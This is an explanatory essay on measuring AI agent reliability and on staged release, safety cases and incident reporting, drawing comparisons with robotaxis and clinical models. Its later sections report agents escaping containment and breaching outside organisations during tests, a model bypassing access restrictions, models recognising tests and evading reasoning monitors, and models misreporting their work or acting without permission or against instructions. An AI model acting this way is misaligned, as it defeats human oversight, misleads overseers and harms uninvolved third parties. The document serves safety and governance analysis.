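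In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

Waymo's 2023 method addresses this problem by requiring writers to record the limitations of each argument and their reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Safety specialists who don't run the tests write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Assurance 2.0 also makes defeaters an explicit part of the case. These measures help most with objections that someone at the company has thought of. They do less about commercial pressure, because the writers and reviewers all work for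 the company that wants to launch.

Hiring an outside assessor only partly removes that difficulty. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, and the review criticised it for failing to do its job properly. An assessor is more likely to find faults if it can see the raw data, choose what to examine and publish its objections, and if the developer cannot easily replace it with a more lenient one.

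Liu and colleagues propose that a third party test the finished car without relying on the company's account of how it works. They found a roundabout fault in Autoware, which supports the idea. But the driving tests did not include remote assistants, so they could not have revealed an error like the one in Waymo's January school-bus incident.

A cheaper safeguard would be to require companies to publish their forecasts. Waymo already predicts its collision rate before each release and later compares it with the actual rate. If it filed the prediction and its targets with a regulator before the release, outsiders could later check how often its safety cases had been too optimistic. This would take years for deaths, but could take only months for minor crashes and traffic violations.

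## How far reliability can be measured for general AI systems

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on its own to complete a task, for example by opening files, running code or sending payments. A company that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work faces a similar decision to a robotaxi company that wants to remove its safety drivers. The robotaxi company can count crashes per mile in a stated domain and compare the result with human drivers. There are no agreed equivalents of these measures for agents, and the most plausible ones depend on the kind of work the agent does.

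| Driverless car | Office agent that pays invoices | Coding agent | Clinical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mile | Invoices, or money paid out | Changes to the code, or hours of work | Consultations, or prescriptions |
| Operational design domain | Approved suppliers, one currency, a limit on each payment | Named code repositories and permitted tools | Stated conditions, age groups and drugs |
| Human benchmark | Clerks' errors on similar invoices | Faults that programmers introduce in similar code | Clinicians' errors with similar patients |

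### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm wants its agent to make fewer than one wrong payment per 10,000 invoices. By the 3/F rule, the agent must process about 30,000 representative invoices without an error to show this at 95% confidence. A firm that receives 2,000 invoices a month would need 15 months. That is much easier than driving 275 million miles, because the target is far less strict. But wrong payments are usually harder to notice than crashes and may go undetected for months. If the firm's checks catch only half of them, it needs about 60,000 invoices with no detected errors.

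Counting invoices treats all errors as equal. Suppose 9,900 of the firm's invoices are for $200 and 100 are for $100,000, and the agent sends one of the large payments to the wrong account. It has failed on one invoice in 10,000 but misdirected about one dollar in 120. The right measure of exposure depends on the harm, as with Waymo's empty miles.

The firm can enforce part of the agent's domain with ordinary software that blocks payments over the limit or to unapproved suppliers. The contents of the invoices are harder to restrict. Rules about supplier, currency and amount do not exclude cases where an approved supplier delivers half an order, issues a credit note or writes that its bank details have changed.

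The human benchmark is probably the hardest to establish. A firm may know how many of its clerks' errors it has found, but not how many they made. Estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, so if clerks make one error per 1,000 invoices, the firm would have to recheck about 96,000 invoices. Clerks also rarely work alone. If a manager approves every large payment and the agent would replace both people, the benchmark is the error rate of the clerk and manager together.

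### How errors compound over many steps

If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

An AI agent might take 20 steps to pay an invoice, including reading it, finding the order and checking the delivery. If the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would get about one invoice in 50 wrong. To make only one error per 10,000 invoices, it could fail at no more than about one step in 200,000.

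This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it detects and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.99%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. An agent's ability to check its own work can therefore matter as much as its accuracy at each step.

### Time horizons and the half-life model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length at which it should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*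 explains that the 80% horizon comes from the same curve, so it is not a separate measurement.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had proposed a simple model that links the two figures. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per hour of human work, its success rate declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

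chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Under the model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, which would be about 5 hours for Mythos Preview. The table extends this prediction to higher success rates and compares it with the type of curve METR uses, drawn through Mythos Preview's two published figures. Both columns treat the 50% horizon of 16 hours as exact.

| Success rate | Task length with a constant chance of failure | Task length on a curve through both figures |
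|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds | 1 second |

The last two rows are extrapolations, not predictions for an invoice agent, which would repeat one narrow job. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% standard does not address reliability at all and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. The table supports his objection, since two reasonable curves that agree at 50% differ by a factor of eight at 99.99%.

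Measurement error could explain why the 80% horizon is shorter than Ord's model predicts. METR (2026) warned that its estimates of how long tasks take humans are noisy, which tends to make 80% horizons too short and may make the best models' 50% horizons too long. One correction would cut those 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a cut as large as 60% or no cut at all. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were 11 hours instead of 16, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours, close to METR's figure.

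Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion either, because the curve mixes tasks of different difficulty.

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 100 hours. The average success rate would be 75% for one-hour tasks, 47% for ten-hour tasks and 44% for twenty-hour tasks. The curve falls steeply and then flattens because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by the ten-hour mark. The chance of failure per hour is constant within every task, so the flattening does not mean that agents become more dependable later in a task.

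Repeated runs can help test whether the chance of failure per hour is constant within each task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, provided long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. In METR's older data, Zhao found that both runs of the shorter task succeeded more often than the single run of the longer one for all five frontier models. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The pattern might mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. If agents do become less reliable during a long run, the invoice firm should start a new run for each invoice, but splitting the work makes no difference if the failure rate is constant.

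### The limits of METR's tasks

METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. By the 3/F rule, an agent that solved all 31 would show only that it fails fewer than about one in ten such tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Before Mythos Preview, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

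The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

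METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. By contrast, if an invoice agent pays a fraudster, the money may be impossible to recover.

Records from real work suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, months after METR measured Mythos Preview, the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training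 runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that at 80% success, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because they come from a critic and compare different kinds of task. But OpenAI's own figures also show that a benchmark horizon can greatly overstate how long an agent can work alone.

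METR revised its task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as harder to measure than before. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a program can check, but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent's record on coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can decide if a disputed invoice is valid.

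### Consistency, rewording and calibration

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average success in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions, and again with five rewordings of the instructions. The researchers also made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

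The consistency score for each task was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA.

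Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers just reworded an instruction. If the invoice firm words every test request the same way, it could therefore overestimate how well the agent will handle requests from different staff.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80% confidence. But an agent could give 98% confidence on every invoice, be right 98% of the time, and still leave the firm no way to find the other 2%. The firm needs the agent's confidence to be lower when it is wrong, so that doubtful invoices can go to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues call this property "discrimination". It generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

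Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests, which is worrying for an agent that handles payments. Newer models broke fewer rules. But running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, so even a perfect result could not have ruled out a 2% failure rate.

METR's data on consistency differ from the results of Rabanser and colleagues. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Part of the difference may come from METR's range of tasks, many of which are very easy or very hard for a given model. Zhao also cites a finding that the horizon for succeeding once is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for succeeding four times in a row. On METR's tasks, then, failures come more from tasks that the model usually fails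 than from bad luck on a single run.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Until a rare failure occurs in testing, a tester can estimate only an upper limit on its rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a safe answer in testing still has some probability of producing a harmful one later. The researchers estimate this probability for each query in a sample, measure how the highest probabilities grow with sample size, and extrapolate to the number of queries expected in service. They reported useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

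Suppose the invoice firm tests 1,000 invoices and estimates the chance that the agent pays the wrong account for each one. The riskiest invoice has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in a million chance, so risk rises tenfold as invoices become ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of a million invoices would have about a 1 in 100 chance of causing a wrong payment, even though the firm has not yet seen a wrong payment.

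Estimating such small chances is feasible when the failure is a specific piece of text, because a tester can calculate the probability that the model will write it. It is much harder when the failure is an agent reaching the wrong account, which could happen through thousands of different sequences of steps. The tester must also specify the failure in advance, and the invoices the system handles in use must resemble those in the sample.

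### Attackers and open-ended tasks

Few road users try to make a robotaxi crash, but a fraudster can profit from misleading an invoice agent. An attacker with access to the same model can privately test 10,000 versions of a false invoice, then send the one that works to every firm that uses the model. A record of 30,000 clean invoices shows how seldom ordinary invoices cause errors, but not how often the agent will fail when attackers choose invoices to exploit its weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, so their robustness scores do not measure this failure rate either.

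A general agent can also leave its intended task in ways that a car cannot. A robotaxi can steer, brake and accelerate, and the map limits where it goes. An agent with access to email, a web browser and the accounts system might respond to a rejected payment by editing the supplier's record or opening a new account, and nobody can list all such actions beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without requesting the required confirmation. The firm can remove access to tools the agent does not need, but each removal also limits the work it can do.

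### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in service, which may not be true if the model can tell the two apart. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts from both tests and real use. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. This shows that models can often recognise a test, but it does not show that they behave better when they do.

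If AI systems behave better when they recognise a test, the error in their measured failure rate could be large. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and makes no errors in them, but fails once in 1,000 tasks when it takes the task to be real. In 30,000 tests it would fail about three times, so the tester would estimate one failure per 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would not correct the estimate.

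Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by using real invoices and real software instead of invented ones. They can also compare the agent's error rate in tests with its rate in service, although for rare errors this comparison needs as much exposure as the original measurement.

### Harms without a common scale

Crash statistics separate property damage, injury and death, but no standard scale ranks the errors an invoice agent can make, such as paying a bill twice, paying a criminal, or revealing a supplier's bank details. The firm could measure the two payment errors in money, but not the leak. A coding agent may introduce a security flaw that does no harm for years and then exposes millions of people's records.

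Rabanser and colleagues gave violations of low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score depends on the frequency of violations multiplied by their average weight. By this measure, an agent that commits 40 low-severity violations per 1,000 tasks is as safe as one that commits 10 high-severity violations. But a firm might accept 40 late payments and not 10 payments to criminals. If high-severity violations had a weight of 10, the second agent would count as ten times worse, and the test data do not determine which weight is right. Because averages can hide rare, severe harm, the researchers report safety separately from their overall reliability score.

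### How much cheap reruns can replace

AI developers can answer some of these objections by running far more tests than a carmaker could. If an agent takes three minutes per invoice, a firm running 1,000 copies at once can test it on 30,000 invoices in 90 minutes. The firm can repeat the whole test after every software update, so it does not have to decide how much evidence from the old version still counts. It can also test the agent on past invoices as they arrived, whereas a driving simulator has to imitate the road. Because the firm knows from its records how often each kind of invoice occurs, it can use importance sampling, which means testing a larger share of difficult invoices and weighting the results to correct for this.

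The firm still needs 30,000 different invoices. Suppose it runs 300 invoices 100 times each without an error. If the agent's success depends entirely on the invoice, the 30,000 runs provide no more evidence than one run of each invoice, and they rule out only a failure rate above one in 100. METR's repeated runs suggest that real agents are closer to this case than to one where every run is independent. For the same reason, having three copies of one agent vote on each payment would prevent fewer errors than if the copies failed independently, as with redundant aircraft software.

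Someone must also know the right answer for every invoice. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If the firm's records are wrong for one invoice in 1,000, a perfect agent would appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000. Staff would have to investigate every apparent failure and could still miss cases where the agent repeated a mistake in the records.

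A firm with a large, well-checked archive of past bills can measure ordinary errors before its agent pays any bills. For tasks that take a person weeks, there may be no such archive. Running more copies of the agent doesn't create more test tasks. People have to write each new task, define success and measure how often human workers achieve it.

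## How staged release and safety cases apply to other AI systems

Hospitals with a new diagnostic model and AI companies with a new agent often have to decide on its release before anyone can measure its failure rate well. Robotaxi companies dealt with this problem by starting with a few supervised cars and expanding step by step. The argument that other high-risk AI should follow them runs like this:

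1. Testers cannot find every rare failure before release.
2. Limited exposure limits harm.
3. Evidence from one stage can justify the next.
4. Developers should therefore release high-risk AI in stages.

### How well the premises hold

Testing very likely misses rare failures in a general AI agent, because the agent has even more ways to go wrong than a car.

The claim that limited exposure limits harm is much less secure. The expected harm in any stage is the exposure times the failure rate times the average harm per failure, and staging reduces only the exposure. For cars that is usually enough, because one crash rarely kills more than a few people. A robotaxi that killed one person per 10 million miles would be about nine times as deadly as a human driver, but over a first stage of 100,000 miles it would kill 0.01 people on average.

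Suppose instead that an agent with access to a power grid fails badly once in 10 million tasks, and each such failure kills 1,000 people. A first stage of 100,000 tasks would kill 10 people on average. To bring the expected deaths down to the robotaxi's 0.01, the developer would have to stop after 100 tasks, which would reveal almost nothing about the agent.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm as one of the criteria for tracking a risk. Releasing a system in small steps helps little against such a risk. As the bootstrapping example showed, small steps mainly limit how many units are in service when a mishap happens, which is no protection if a single unit can do the damage.

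Staged release also requires the developer to be able to withdraw the system. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do this, as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from six cities. Once a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, withdrawal is impossible because anyone may have copied them. Publishing the weights is therefore the last stage of release, however few people download them at first, and the developer needs all its evidence beforehand.

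The more the next stage differs from the current one, the less the current stage's evidence justifies moving to it. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 10 million sessions, and 1,000 employees use it for 20 sessions a day each. They have an 11% chance of seeing the failure within two months. If the company then releases the model and the public starts 50 million sessions a day, the failure will occur about five times a day. The public also includes attackers, whom the employees' sessions did not represent.

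### Silent trials of clinical AI

Clinical prediction models are well suited to staged release, since a wrong prediction usually affects one patient and the hospital can switch the model off. The first stage is usually a silent trial, in which the hospital runs the model on current patients and logs its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

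*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random patient with an obstruction above a random patient without one. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50, the same as guessing, in the silent trial.

The researchers traced the collapse to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was obstructed, and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. No clinician had acted on the useless predictions, so the failure did not harm any patients.

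Hospitals that skip this stage rely on the developer's own tests. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, a medical-records company, that hundreds of US hospitals already used. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model scored 0.63 on the same scale as the kidney model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, which is also a reason to test it locally.

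A silent trial doesn't test how clinicians react to the predictions, just as silent running in a car doesn't test how other drivers react. Doctors may trust a wrong prediction, or stop reading alerts after too many false ones. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm in the log if a nurse independently noticed the danger and prevented it. The next stage is therefore monitored use, in which clinicians see the predictions but still make the decisions, while the hospital counts missed cases and false alarms. Clinicians, like safety drivers, can become complacent.

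### Change control plans

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, it lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it must still submit one for any other significant change.

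For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a sepsis model every year on recent patients, as long as the new version detects at least 85% of the cases in a fixed test set with no more false alarms than before. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Robotaxi companies in the United States do not have to agree on any such test with NHTSA before they update their software.

A plan covers only the changes the manufacturer foresaw and the effects its tests measure. Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature. Testing only the predictions would have missed it, but repeating the tests of the whole car might have caught it. The FDA also does not review every prediction tool that hospitals use.

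### How OpenAI staged its models in 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how internal deployment revealed failures that none of the existing tests had covered. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on an internal chat service, but the rules of the public contest it was working on asked for a public submission. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results publicly.

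OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite the method. The method was harmless, but if the model had published patients' records, closing the submission would not have made them private again.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine. The command timed out, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

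OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The company did not state how much work the model had done in that time, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. Still, staged release worked as intended, because a small group of users met failures that testers had missed and the company could go back a stage.

GPT-6 Astra went through a different kind of staging. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that this was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use, as OpenAI wrote in a policy statement. (Alignment here means how far a model's behaviour respects its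 developers' goals and limits.)

OpenAI staged Astra's release more by capability than by number of users. It planned to make the model widely available soon, but to give only a small group access to its most advanced cyber abilities. That group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Staging by capability suits a system whose worst failures would be very harmful, because it reduces the harm from each failure as well as the exposure. It works only if the restrictions hold. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, would have to stop the rest.

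At the end of September OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI held the model back because it was not always honest about what it had or had not done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission. Holding back a finished product while competing closely with Anthropic is better evidence that OpenAI's release process works than approving every model would be.

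OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to its system card, a safety report published with it, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to a passage of the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That weakness resembles one of the two that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI sets its own standard for release, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it held both models to the same one.

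The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes make passing a release gate weaker evidence of how the model will behave at the next stage.

Some models may never reach the public. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control in internal tests. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

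### When testing exposes outsiders

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

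The agents ran with reduced safeguards, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Testers normally reduce safeguards when they want to know what a model can do at its most dangerous. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. In this respect, the test was more dangerous to outsiders than a release would have been.

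Anthropic disclosed a similar problem the same month. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A closed track can contain a car because the car cannot open the gate. An AI agent is contained by software, and these tests measure its ability to find ways through software. Developers can therefore rely less on the barrier as agents improve. The people outside the test had not agreed to take part, and they could not prepare for it because they did not know about it.

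OpenAI responded by monitoring its tests and training much more closely. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This was a better test than the replay because the engineers did not know the failure in advance.

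Early detection gave staff a chance to act during the training run rather than a week later, though it did not prevent the escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access.

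For capable agents, exposure therefore begins in training, well before release. A staging plan that starts with the first customer leaves out training, which is when the July break-in happened.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

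Under the guidelines, developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They should also track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which training must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

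*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The September guidelines name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. All three work for the company that wants the run to continue, which is also a weakness of robotaxi safety cases. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. He considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

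*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Researchers have distinguished from the start four kinds of argument that a safety case could use, and events in 2026 have made each harder to defend.

| Argument | What the developer must show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | OpenAI rates Astra as able to attack many well-protected systems |
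| Control | Safeguards would stop the model | Models got past OpenAI's containment in July and September |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm but would not | Models increasingly recognise tests of their behaviour |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | The advisers need a safety case of their own |

Some of the criticism comes from specialists in safety assurance, the discipline that developed safety cases for other industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. One difficulty is that a safety case has to state the context in which the system will be used. For a robotaxi, that context is its operational design domain, and for a sepsis model it is a hospital ward. A general model has millions of users with different purposes, so a single safety case for it has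 no definite context to state.

This objection applies less to a training run, which takes place on known computers with known tools. The safety case for a run might include the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The September incident would have disproved that claim within minutes, and the developer would have known which part of the argument to repair. An incomplete safety case is useful if its claims are specific enough for an incident to refute and the run stops when one is refuted.

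### Reporting incidents

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a company to report a crash above a stated severity if the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the software was to blame. NHTSA publishes most of the data, which made the outside checks of Waymo's record possible.

Incident reporting for other AI systems has no equally clear trigger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify on other grounds, for instance because the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and so showed a higher risk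 of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first. The state keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles its duties under this law and the EU's AI Act. The US still had no federal equivalent in September 2026, when OpenAI urged Congress to require incident reports, independent assessments and testing standards for the most advanced systems, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

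It is also unclear what a reporting rule should count. Mowshowitz argues that when a model tries to break its limits, the attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. These attempts are like near misses, and they are common enough to reveal a trend long before anyone is hurt. But a company that monitors more of its models' activity will find more of them, so judging companies by the total would encourage them to monitor less. Disengagement counts have the same problem. Axios reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but that figure means little without the number of tasks the models attempted and the share that anyone monitored, so a useful report would include both.

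The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date, originally 2 August 2026, applies to uses that the AI Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring. The second, originally 2 August 2027, applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, organisations that deploy such systems in Europe have to set most of these safeguards themselves or rely on other law.

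### What a deployer can do

A deployer, such as a hospital or a firm that wants an agent to pay its invoices, cannot fix the model but can decide where to use it. It should use the model only under conditions that the evidence covers. A hospital that ran its silent trial on adult wards has no evidence about how the model performs on children. For an agent, the limits should include the payment caps and tool restrictions described earlier.

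The deployer should set the criteria for moving to the next stage before it sees any results. A hospital might decide to show a sepsis model's alerts to clinicians only if the model detects at least 80% of cases in the silent trial, with at most three false alarms for each true one. The hospital should also decide in advance how many sepsis cases the trial will include. With 50 cases, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and with 200 cases about 5.5.

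A fallback has to work when people need it. OpenAI built a system called Control Room to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but the company has released no independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system, according to CIOL. A hospital can test its own fallback by switching the model off for a week, with notice, and checking whether nurses still find patients with sepsis. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so the invoice firm should also hold large payments for a day before they leave the bank.

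Every update requires repeating the tests, including tests of things the update was not meant to change. Mowshowitz reports from the system card that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to misuse and had to adjust them before release. The kidney model shows that changing the image format can do as much damage as changing the software. Deployers that use a vendor's model should ask for notice of each new version and keep a private set of their own past cases to test it on.

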